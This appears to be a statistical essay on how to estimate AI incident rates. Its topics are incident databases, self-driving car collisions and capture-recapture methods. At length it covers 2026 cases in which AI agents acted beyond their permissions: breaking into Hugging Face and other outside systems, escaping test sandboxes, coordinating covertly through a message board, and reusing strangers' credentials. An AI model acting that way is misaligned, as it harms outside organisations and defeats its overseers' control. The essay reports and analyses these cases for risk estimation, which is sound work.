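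AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in case media reports lagged behind the collisions. The highest correlation was 0.199, with AIID two months behind, and it wasn't statistically significant.

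Some of this weakness would arise even if AIID's entries were a fair sample. Suppose California had ten collisions in an average month, with a standard deviation of five, and AIID contained a random 6% of them. The correlation would be only about 0.37, because such a small sample is mostly noise. The observed correlation is even lower, which suggests that the media's choice of stories weakens it further.

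Abraham and colleagues also divided each series into six phases modelled on the course of an epidemic, such as "Rare Occurrence", "Rapid Expansion" and "Endemic Mitigated". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore

$$\frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097}=0.062,$$

where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. This comparison is somewhat harsh. In 46 of the 85 months AIID had no incident, which put the month in a "No Evidenced Occurrence" phase that never applied to the state's series. Those months couldn't agree. In the other 39, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance, which is still poor.

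AIID and the collision reports differed most when Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Most of Cruise's cars left the road, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID's series rose slightly because the story received so much coverage, so a reader of AIID alone would have thought danger was increasing.

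Dividing the 39 AIID incidents from December 2020 to November 2024 by the 23.4 million autonomous miles reported in California gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell over the period while the raw count stayed flat, which Abraham and colleagues take as a sign that the incidents were due to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. However, the fall wasn't statistically significant, and the 39 incidents include some from outside California. Human drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but comparing the two rates can't show that these cars are safer, because AIID includes near misses and leaves out most minor collisions.

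Abraham and colleagues conclude that nobody can work out the exact likelihood of harm from current reporting, and that automatic methods applied to a list like AIID are inadequate. They think that experts who know the industry can still judge which phase a type of incident is in. To demonstrate this, they read the AIID reports and identified three turning points from the arrival and departure of Waymo and Cruise, without using the state's data. But they had to assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents come from changes in mileage. That may be true of self-driving cars, but assuming it means the method can't test whether the risk per mile has changed.

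### Duplicates and merged lists

Combining several databases should catch more incidents, if someone removes the duplicates. Li and colleagues merged AIID with AIAAIC and kept the 499 cases in which generative AI was at fault. They didn't use the OECD monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. Merging is slow, partly because AIID and AIAAIC share only six data fields by Agarwal and Nene's count.

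The same story can appear in many social media posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups from the same 60-day period if the product, the type of action and enough of the text matched. They also checked 14 widely shared stories by hand. They acknowledge that this may have left some duplicates and merged some separate cases. Merging separate cases is a particular risk with AI agents, because two customers can lose their files to the same product in the same way within a week. Their posts will look like duplicates, but they should count as two events when a rate is calculated.

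### Estimating what nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If they mark 100, and 20 of the next 100 they catch have marks, then the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish. This method is called *capture-recapture*. For two lists with $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents, of which $m$ are on both, the estimated total is

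$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful if both lists depend on the same newspapers. Suppose national newspapers covered 300 of 1,000 incidents. Each list includes 60% of those 300 and 5% of the other 700, and the editors work independently.

| | In national newspapers | Not in them | Total |
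|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| On the first list | 180 | 35 | 215 |
| On the second list | 180 | 35 | 215 |
| On both lists | 108 | about 2 | about 110 |

The formula gives 215 × 215/110, or about 420 incidents. The two lists together contain 320, so an analyst would conclude that about 100 are missing, when 680 actually are. Newspapers drew both editors to the same stories, and the resulting large overlap lowers the estimate, making the lists look nearly complete. Copying between lists has the same effect, and AIAAIC was the source of 25 of AIID's incidents in May 2024.

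Other errors make the estimate too high. If the analyst fails to match 30 of the 110 shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the estimate rises from 420 to about 580. The estimate is also too high when the lists cover different kinds of incident, because they then overlap less. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that AIID contained only a small fraction of their incidents, partly because AIID's editors don't search X for screenshots of misbehaving agents. AIID and AIAAIC both rely on the press, so an estimate based on them is more likely to be too low and is best read as a rough minimum.

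An analyst can also calculate the smallest and largest values the true number could take, rather than a single estimate. Srivastava and Sah suggest applying methods of this kind, developed by the economist Charles Manski, to incident databases. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent, and 200 of them disclose whether it caused a serious incident last year. Four say it did. If we know nothing about the other 800, the number of affected companies could be anywhere from 4 to 804, or 0.4% to 80.4% of the total.

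If the silent companies had incidents no more often than the others, at most 20 were affected, and the upper limit of this range falls to 2%. But that assumption may be wrong, because companies may keep silent when they have had an incident. To put an upper limit on the total from a plain list, the analyst needs a lower limit on the chance that an incident is recorded. If at least one incident in ten gets onto the list, Stanford's count of 362 incidents for 2025 implies a total between 362 and 3,620. Nobody has measured that chance for AI incidents in general.

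### What companies know and what they must report

A company that runs an AI service can count how often people use the service as well as how often the AI misbehaves. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore say that developers' internal monitoring could provide the base rates that posts on X can't. They also suspect that many programmers see AI misbehave at work but can't share what they see because their employers require confidentiality.

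New laws will require companies to give governments some of this information. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Act doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports.

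Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, but some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. Few of the Observatory's 698 incidents would meet that standard. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

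These laws should make governments more likely to learn about the most serious incidents, though the public will mostly see summaries. Unlike California's rules for self-driving cars, they don't require companies to report how much people use their systems, so even a complete list of reported incidents would give a count but not a rate.

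## Are serious AI incidents independent and alike enough to be repeated draws?

Most entries in the AI incident databases contain too little detail to show whether the incidents count as repeated draws of the same kind of event. In 2026, however, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published long accounts of cases in which their AI agents acted without permission on other people's computer systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by running programs or browsing the web.

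### Thirteen cases

The table counts a case as serious if an agent acted without authorisation on a real outside system, even if the attempt failed. The Anthropic entries are based on the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a longer assessment that it published on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The entry for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report from the same day. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises the four cases that OpenAI confirmed to the New York Times.

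| Developer and what happened | Setting | Event (2026) | Disclosure (2026) | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Cybersecurity test | January | 9 September | At least 1 |
| Anthropic: a model took data from a real company and deleted records | Cybersecurity test | April to July | 30 July | 1 |
| Anthropic: a model published malicious software and got into a security company | Cybersecurity test | April to July | 30 July | 1, though the software ran on 15 systems |
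| Anthropic: a model broke into a company's web application | Cybersecurity test | April to July | 30 July | 1 |
| OpenAI: agents used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials | Training and research | 13 and 26 May | 26 August | 1 |
| OpenAI: agents tried to get into a University of New Mexico library | Data gathering | 25–26 May | By 24 September | 1 |
| OpenAI: agents tried to get into Data USA, a public data site | Data gathering | 28 May | By 24 September | 1 |
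| OpenAI: agents got non-public files from Australia's Medicare statistics service | Data gathering | 18 June | By 24 September | 1 |
| OpenAI: agents tried to get into the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Data gathering | 20–21 June | By 24 September | 1 |
| OpenAI: agents broke into Hugging Face | Cybersecurity test | 9–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services |
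| Anthropic and OpenAI: agents took unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public project | Test by the UK AI Security Institute | By early August | 4 August | At least 1 |
| OpenAI: agents accessed data from US government websites | Training or testing | Summer | Late September | Several |
| OpenAI: an agent escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot | Training | 20 September | Late September | 1 |

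The figure of four other services comes from an OpenAI statement quoted by MyJoyOnline. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) cover the government websites.

The list is incomplete. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but had taken months to find or disclose them. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had by then documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

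Some cases are also hard to classify. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* asks whether crossing a boundary counts as an incident if the agent doesn't compromise any system. Until there is a standard, each company can decide this for itself, which affects how many incidents it counts.

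### One attack or seven hundred?

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages on a message board and get online. Some then went to Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with two METR staff members, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board from 7 to 13 July and that 700 joined the attack.

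This counts as one event or 700 depending on what one wants to forecast. An insurer treats a hailstorm that dents 700 cars as one storm, and someone estimating how often AI agents attack a company should count one attack. Someone who wants to know how readily an agent joins an attack has 1,200 observations, but they are far from independent. One agent found login credentials for Hugging Face and shared them with the others. Another had doubts about running unauthorised code but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO". OpenAI also found agents that refused to take part after reading the board, and a few that tried to stop the transfer of private data.

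To see what this dependence does to an estimate, suppose that each of $n$ agents joins with probability $p$ and that every pair of agents has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the number who join is the sum of $n$ variances, each $p(1-p)$, and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each $\rho\,p(1-p)$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the share who join:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With $\rho=0$ this is the ordinary formula for independent cases. Otherwise the $n$ agents are worth only $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. For 700 out of 1,200, a share of 58%, the results are:

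| Correlation between two agents | Equivalent number of independent agents | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 56% to 61% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 48% to 68% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 28% to 89% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice between two agents, yet it makes the interval more than three times as wide.

De Finetti's theorem helps explain where the correlation comes from. Suppose the agents within each group are exchangeable, and each group has its own chance that a member joins an attack. Then $\rho$ is the variance of that chance across groups, divided by $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the average chance. If the chance is 20% in half of all groups and 80% in the other half, $\rho$ is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36, so a group of any size is equivalent to fewer than three independent agents. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the Hugging Face attack alone, because $\rho$ measures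 how much such groups differ and the attack involved only one.

### Incidents that come in batches

Counts of incidents are *overdispersed* when they vary more than they would if incidents happened independently at a constant rate. One common reason is that a single mistake leads to several incidents. All four Anthropic cases in the table happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In each, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The four cases involved seven test runs, and in four of those runs the model attacked the same company.

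Suppose such errors occur independently, three a year on average, and each leads to four incidents. The expected number of incidents is then 12 a year. If the incidents were independent, the variance of the yearly count would also be 12, and its standard deviation would be 3.5. Because they come in fours, the variance is $3\times4^2=48$ and the standard deviation is 6.9. An analyst who ignored the batches would report an interval half as wide as it should be.

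The effect on quiet years is even larger. The chance of a year without any incidents is about one in 160,000 if 12 independent incidents are expected, but 5% if three errors are expected. A quiet year is much weaker evidence of improvement than it would be if the incidents were independent. An analyst who uses the rule of three has to apply it to opportunities for an error.

### Earlier incidents can change later ones

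Gilboa and colleagues required that past cases not influence the outcome being forecast. The OpenAI cases violate this requirement in both directions.

Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, during training. OpenAI says in its technical report that the main model behind the July attack was trained while the message board and an unintended route to the internet were available. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and attempts to get around restrictions became more common over one of the training runs. Training also rewarded some of this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks that may have contributed to the attack. If so, what agents got away with in May and June made the agents in July more dangerous. On 19 July, agents using a different model also found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's own systems.

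Incidents also lead people to take precautions. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began reviewing them. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the model that drove the Hugging Face attack, and it later paused some training of its newest models. These pauses reduce exposure as well as risk, so a fall in incidents during August would not by itself show that the agents had become safer.

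OpenAI had strengthened its security before the case of 20 September, but this did not prevent it. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November over the year's incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. No court has tested the complaint's claims.

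### Disclosures that prompt disclosures

The dates in the table show another kind of dependence, in the record rather than among the agents. The events began in January, but nobody disclosed any until 16 July. All 13 disclosures then came within about ten weeks.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted much of this. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour and found three incidents within a day. Anthropic says the two affected organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, including the January case. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. If the search worked well, Anthropic's record of incidents is now fairly complete for the activity it covers. But the company used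 Claude to review the 9.2 million records that an initial scan had flagged, and Claude may miss some of the same things as the models under review.

OpenAI has been reviewing how its agents used the internet, and SecurityWeek reports that the review was still under way in late September. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the California complaint, the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents but had told investigators about more than 80. Not all of these were necessarily successful attacks. Inc. Russia adds that, according to the state, OpenAI notified dozens of organisations and most of the episodes had not become public. If these claims are right, the published cases are about a third of the total, and there is no reason to assume they are typical.

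One company's disclosure may also affect incident counts elsewhere. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above its previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. That period included the Hugging Face disclosures, which could have made people more likely to post about misbehaving agents.

A statistician who treated disclosure dates as event dates would see no incidents for half a year, then a sudden wave. Using event dates removes this error, but the counts for recent months are still too low because some incidents haven't been disclosed yet. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare case, and Anthropic took about eight to find and disclose the January case.

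### How alike are the cases?

The agents had very different permissions. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents in the Hugging Face case offline. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that the company didn't know about, and the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access on purpose. In the four data-gathering cases, agents doing ordinary online research met a barrier and looked for another way to get the data.

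Safeguards matter even more. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Estimating ChatGPT's risk from tests without these safeguards could therefore overstate it by a factor of 100, and estimating the risk inside the laboratory from ChatGPT could understate it by as much.

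The models changed within months too. Anthropic recreated the malicious software case in a simulation. Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, because the models said they thought they were in a simulation.

In July Anthropic cautiously suggested that its more advanced models responded better. The oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and continued, while the newest stopped. The company then reran the newest model from points in the original record, and in most reruns it kept attacking, so it had stopped in the real case partly by luck. One case per model is too few to distinguish a difference between models from chance, even when investigators can read everything the model did.

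*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, compares the Hugging Face case with the first three Anthropic cases and the UK tests. It finds three conditions in all of them: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. These conditions would be a reasonable basis for a reference class. But IST chose them after seeing which cases had gone wrong, and it didn't compare the cases with tests that ended without incident. Many of those tests may have met the same conditions.

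IST also asks whether the leading companies' models have all crossed a capability threshold. If they have, the years before 2026 provide almost no exposure for this kind of incident, just as the years before 1945 provide none for nuclear war. Two companies had incidents in the same months, but this is weak evidence for such a threshold because one company's disclosure led the other to search.

### What a better case looks like

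Crashes of self-driving cars are much closer to repeated draws. The cars in one fleet run almost the same software on the same streets, the company knows how many miles they drive, and a crash in Phoenix rarely causes one in San Francisco. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo relied on this in a peer-reviewed study of the 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places on the same types of road. Intersection crashes between vehicles that led to a reported injury were 96% less frequent, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. Some clustering would widen that interval, but only severe clustering would remove the difference.

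American roads have recently had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so one would expect only 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death before the upper bound on its death rate fell to the human average. It would need more miles if properly compared with human driving on city streets, which is slower and causes fewer deaths per mile.

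The assumption of repeated draws also becomes weaker over so many miles, because the company will have changed the software many times and moved into new cities. All its cars share that software, so a faulty update could reach them all at once. A record of separate minor crashes contains little information about the chance of that.

### Which groups could one defend?

The cases in the table are clearly not exchangeable as a single set, but partial exchangeability requires that only within groups.

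The most defensible group to treat as repeated draws is a set of runs of one model on one task, with the same permissions and safeguards and no way to communicate with each other. An analyst who knows nothing else about two such runs has no reason to expect an attack in one more than in the other. Anthropic's reruns fit this description. But they support an estimate only for that model in that situation, and companies replace their models every few months.

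The hierarchical model for drug trials treats response rates as exchangeable. The same assumption is hard to defend when forecasting a new AI model's attack rate from those of earlier models, because developers know how the new model differs. They have trained it to avoid the behaviour that caused the last incident, which is a reason to expect a lower rate. It is also more capable, so it may find ways to attack that earlier models missed. With only a handful of models, the data can't show which effect is larger.

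OpenAI's four data-gathering cases form a plausible smaller group. They happened within four weeks, during similar tasks, and in each the agents tried another way in after meeting a barrier. But the two Australian cases came two or three days apart and both involved health data, so they may have had a common origin. Grouping by company alone would be much worse, because it would also include the Hugging Face attack, where the agents had instructions to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

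It is better to count origins than incidents, because incidents with the same origin are not independent. Anthropic's four cases then count as one configuration error, and the four data-gathering cases count as one pattern of behaviour. This reduces the 13 rows to about seven origins, spread over cybersecurity tests, data gathering and other training or research. Nearly all of these origins differ in ways that affect the risk, such as the agents' permissions or the model. An analyst who separates them for that reason is left with groups of one, which are exchangeable whatever probability she gives them.

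## What rate of serious AI incidents can the record support?

Between January and September 2026 there were 13 published cases in which AI agents acted without permission on outside systems, and two more companies, Google and Meta, have reported similar ones. In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. The testers had given a fictional target a domain name that matched a real company's, and had left the test connected to the internet. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* dates Google's disclosure to 18 September. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. If we count Meta's report as one case with one victim, and assume it dates from the same nine months, there were 15 episodes in total.

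### From four developers to more than 100 organisations

If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a *Poisson distribution*. When the expected number is $\lambda$, the probability of exactly $n$ events is

$$\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n}{n!}.$$

An exact 95% interval excludes the values of $\lambda$ that would make the observed count surprisingly high or low. For example, if four events are observed, the interval for the expected number runs from 1.1 to 10.2. Four or more events would happen only 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 1.1, as would four or fewer if it were 10.2.

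The table applies this to the same nine months, counted in four ways. As before, episodes with a common cause share one origin.

| What counts as one event | Count | Compatible expected number | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with at least one case | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 0.4 (0.1 to 1.1) |
| An origin | 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.9) |
| An episode | 15 | 8.4 to 24.7 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.7) |
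| An organisation affected | At least 21 | 13.0 to 32.1 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.6) |

The intervals for developers and organisations don't overlap, so the choice of unit can matter more than chance. The Poisson distribution also fits some units badly. It fits developers badly because there are only a handful of leading ones and each can count only once. Organisations are clustered, with up to five from a single origin, and allowing for this raises the standard error of their count from 4.6 to 8.5. Origins come closest to being independent. If we treat the four incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October as one more origin, there are 10 origins, a count compatible with an expected number between 4.8 and 18.4.

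Even the count of organisations requires judgement about which to include. OpenAI's agents got into four outside accounts during the attack on Hugging Face. They used two for the attack and only read the other two, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation*. The 21 organisations include all four services, but someone could reasonably leave out the two where the agents only read the accounts. Counting individual actions would give far larger numbers. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to one public wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating and hacking.

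These intervals allow for chance but not for missing cases. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). If all of them suffered break-ins, which is not certain, the true count is at least three times the table's upper limit of 32. The number of notified organisations may grow, because OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

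Some disclosures are also too vague to add to a count. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that AI companies had told it about agents reaching the live systems of several Indian organisations. *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* (Aryan) reports that none of the organisations had noticed. The agency didn't name the companies or the victims, so an analyst can't tell whether these are new cases or part of cases already on the list.

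### Months or runs

The monthly rate depends on when the record begins. Starting in January 2026, the month of the first known case, gives one origin a month. Starting a year earlier adds 12 months with no known cases and reduces the rate to 0.4 a month. But the models of early 2025 were less capable, and companies may not have searched their records from that time as closely.

The amount of agent use would be a better measure of exposure, but few companies have published it. Anthropic has come closest, with its review of 141,006 test runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that six of those runs, from three incidents, led to unauthorised access. That is one affected run in 23,500, with a 95% interval from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. Counting the three incidents instead gives a rate of one in 47,000. Counting only the single configuration error behind them gives one in 141,006,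 with a 95% interval from about one in 5.6 million to one in 25,000.

Adding the January run and dividing by the 481 million records in Anthropic's wider search gives one affected run in 69 million. That rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure, although the agents' behaviour was the same. Most of the added records probably came from work in which a model had little opportunity or reason to break into anything, so the smaller denominator is better for forecasting similar tests. Even the smaller denominator may be too large, because a model that could have reached the internet didn't necessarily try.

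There is no comparable figure for the agents that caused OpenAI's cases. AI News reports that OpenAI monitors tens of millions of agent interactions, but these come from coding agents inside the company, not from the tests and data gathering behind the known cases. A forecaster could look for an indirect measure, as Abraham and colleagues do for fake videos and images. They estimate use from how many people have bookmarked the main programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and give older bookmarks less weight. A similar measure might show how fast agent use is growing, but not how many runs gave an agent the chance to attack someone.

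### The chance of another intrusion

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that, in a given month, some developer's AI agent gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems without being told to. She can treat each past month as a case and weight it by how similar it is to the month she is forecasting.

| Months of 2026 | Weight of each | Reason | Months with a known intrusion |
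|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 0.25 | Older models, such as an early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 3 |
| April to July | 0.5 | Newer models, but before companies tightened security | 4 of 4 |
| August and September | 1 | The newest models and the tighter security | 0 of 2 |

A letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office to Anthropic dates the earliest of the company's April-to-July cases to April. For August and September, she leaves out the agent that only reached an outside chatbot, and cases whose date or success is unclear. The similarity-weighted frequency is then

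$$\frac{0.25\times1+0.5\times4+1\times0}{0.25\times3+0.5\times4+1\times2}=\frac{2.25}{4.75}=47\%.$$

The weights leave her with an effective number of about seven months, so the standard error is 19 percentage points even if the months are independent. Other defensible choices move the estimate by as much or more:

| Choice | Estimate for one month |
|---|---|
| Weights as above | 47% |
| All nine months count equally | 56% |
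| Each month before August gets a weight of only 0.1, because security has changed | 19% |
| August and September each had an intrusion that is still undisclosed or hard to classify | 89% |
| One attack directed by people, dated to September, also counts | 68% |

Some earlier cases came out late, so there may well be intrusions that are still undisclosed. The pauses in testing may also make August look safer than it was.

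She has good reason to leave out attacks directed by people, because they have a different cause. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). People chose the targets and tricked the model into helping, so better isolation of a company's tests would not have prevented the attacks. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a larger campaign, reported by the security firm GreyNoise in September 2026, that compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. Including that campaign would raise her count of organisations from 21 to 416 but would add only one month to her weighted frequency.

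The plausible range for a month is therefore roughly 20% to 90%. Even at 19% a month, the chance of at least one intrusion in six months is 71%, and at 47% it is 98%, so an organisation deciding whether to prepare for another such intrusion doesn't need to know which monthly rate is right. These figures assume that the months are independent and that conditions don't change.

### The chance of a catastrophe

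Suppose she wants the yearly probability that an AI system causes a catastrophe with mass deaths. No such case is known in the four years since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The weighted frequency is therefore zero, but the upper bound on the yearly probability is 53%, so the answer depends mostly on her prior.

| Prior | Yearly chance before the four years | Yearly chance after them |
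|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 17% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 10% |
| One year in 100 ($a=1$, $b=99$) | 1% | 0.96% |
| One year in 10,000 ($a=1$, $b=9{,}999$) | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The last two priors hardly change because four years without a catastrophe are what they predict anyway.

She could instead let in cases from elsewhere. Suppose she adds 100 years of the chemical industry, and counts only the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, as a catastrophe. If each chemical year has a weight $w$ and each AI year a weight of 1, the estimate is

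$$\frac{w}{4+100w}.$$

She might choose $w=0.01$ because both industries can harm outsiders when safeguards fail, but a gas leak kills directly, whereas an AI system would have to act through something else. That weight gives an estimate of 0.2%. A weight of 0.1 gives 0.7%, and 0.001 gives 0.02%. The AI record doesn't show which weight is right. If she decided banking software was a better comparison than chemicals, and found no mass deaths there, the estimate would go back to zero.

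The 15 episodes of 2026 show that agents sometimes break into computers, but none of them caused mass deaths, so we can't use them to estimate how often an intrusion leads to a catastrophe.

### A method that sometimes gives no answer

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when a record is good enough to use. The analyst first writes a question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subjects at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. For the agent cases, the question could be "Among test runs by AI developers that could reach the internet, how many led to unauthorised access per year?" To write such a question, the analyst has to choose a unit and a measure of exposure before looking for numbers.

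She then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers:

| Tier | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source, such as official crash reports |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined, with incident databases setting a minimum for harm |
| 3 | Experts who agree on a plausible range |
| 4 | Nowhere: the analyst abstains |

She abstains if the experts can't agree or if their highest estimate is more than 100 times their lowest. By that standard, she would abstain on the rate of AI catastrophe, where estimates run from 0.01% to 17% a year. The estimates for another intrusion differ by less than a factor of five.

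Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on chatbots and self-harm. They asked how many conversations per year involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them, when a user in the United States had sought support. They found two matching records for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2025 records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

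Six of those 12 records were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three were general reports. Two of the general reports accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a study of harmful chatbot characters. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching records for 2025, but only three cases and four harms remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general reports. Assuming one harm per record would therefore give a total that is far too low for the first database and far too high for the OECD's monitor.

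The software used to search the database is supposed to not report a trend if either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had only two. The main estimate did not rely on the database. It started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Combining this with estimates of how many people in the United States use chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's own tests suggested that its default model responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, then 20%, and 8% from October. Applying those rates to every chatbot gave 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

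The number of harmful responses therefore rose by two thirds, while the share of conversations containing one fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of growing exposure and falling harm per exposure "Mitigating". They assign a weight of 59% to that label, 10% to the possibility that harm per conversation had risen, and about 31% to "Unclassifiable". These weights depend on rough guesses that the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5.

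But they calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's share of bad responses, so the fall in harm per conversation is just the fall in that share, averaged over the year. If OpenAI's difficult test questions don't resemble real conversations, or if other companies' chatbots didn't improve as much, the conclusion could be wrong even with an accurate count of conversations.

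Rates of intentional attacks were harder to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues gave no estimate for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Confirmed breaches at these firms in one industry dataset fell from 117 to 50 between two yearly periods, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. There was also no usable exposure figure, because attackers don't report how often they try.

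### Which claims a record can support

Some claims need much less from a record than others. The table puts them in order, starting with the least demanding.

| Claim | What it requires | Agent intrusions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| This kind of event happens | One well-documented case | Supported |
| At least this many happened | Real cases, with no duplicates | Supported |
| They are becoming more or less frequent | A stable chance of being recorded | Not supported |
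| They happen at this rate per unit of use | All the events, and all the use that could have led to them | Roughly, for one company's tests |
| A catastrophe has this probability | Past catastrophes, or a well-tested account of what leads to them | Not supported |

Soon after the July disclosures, Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

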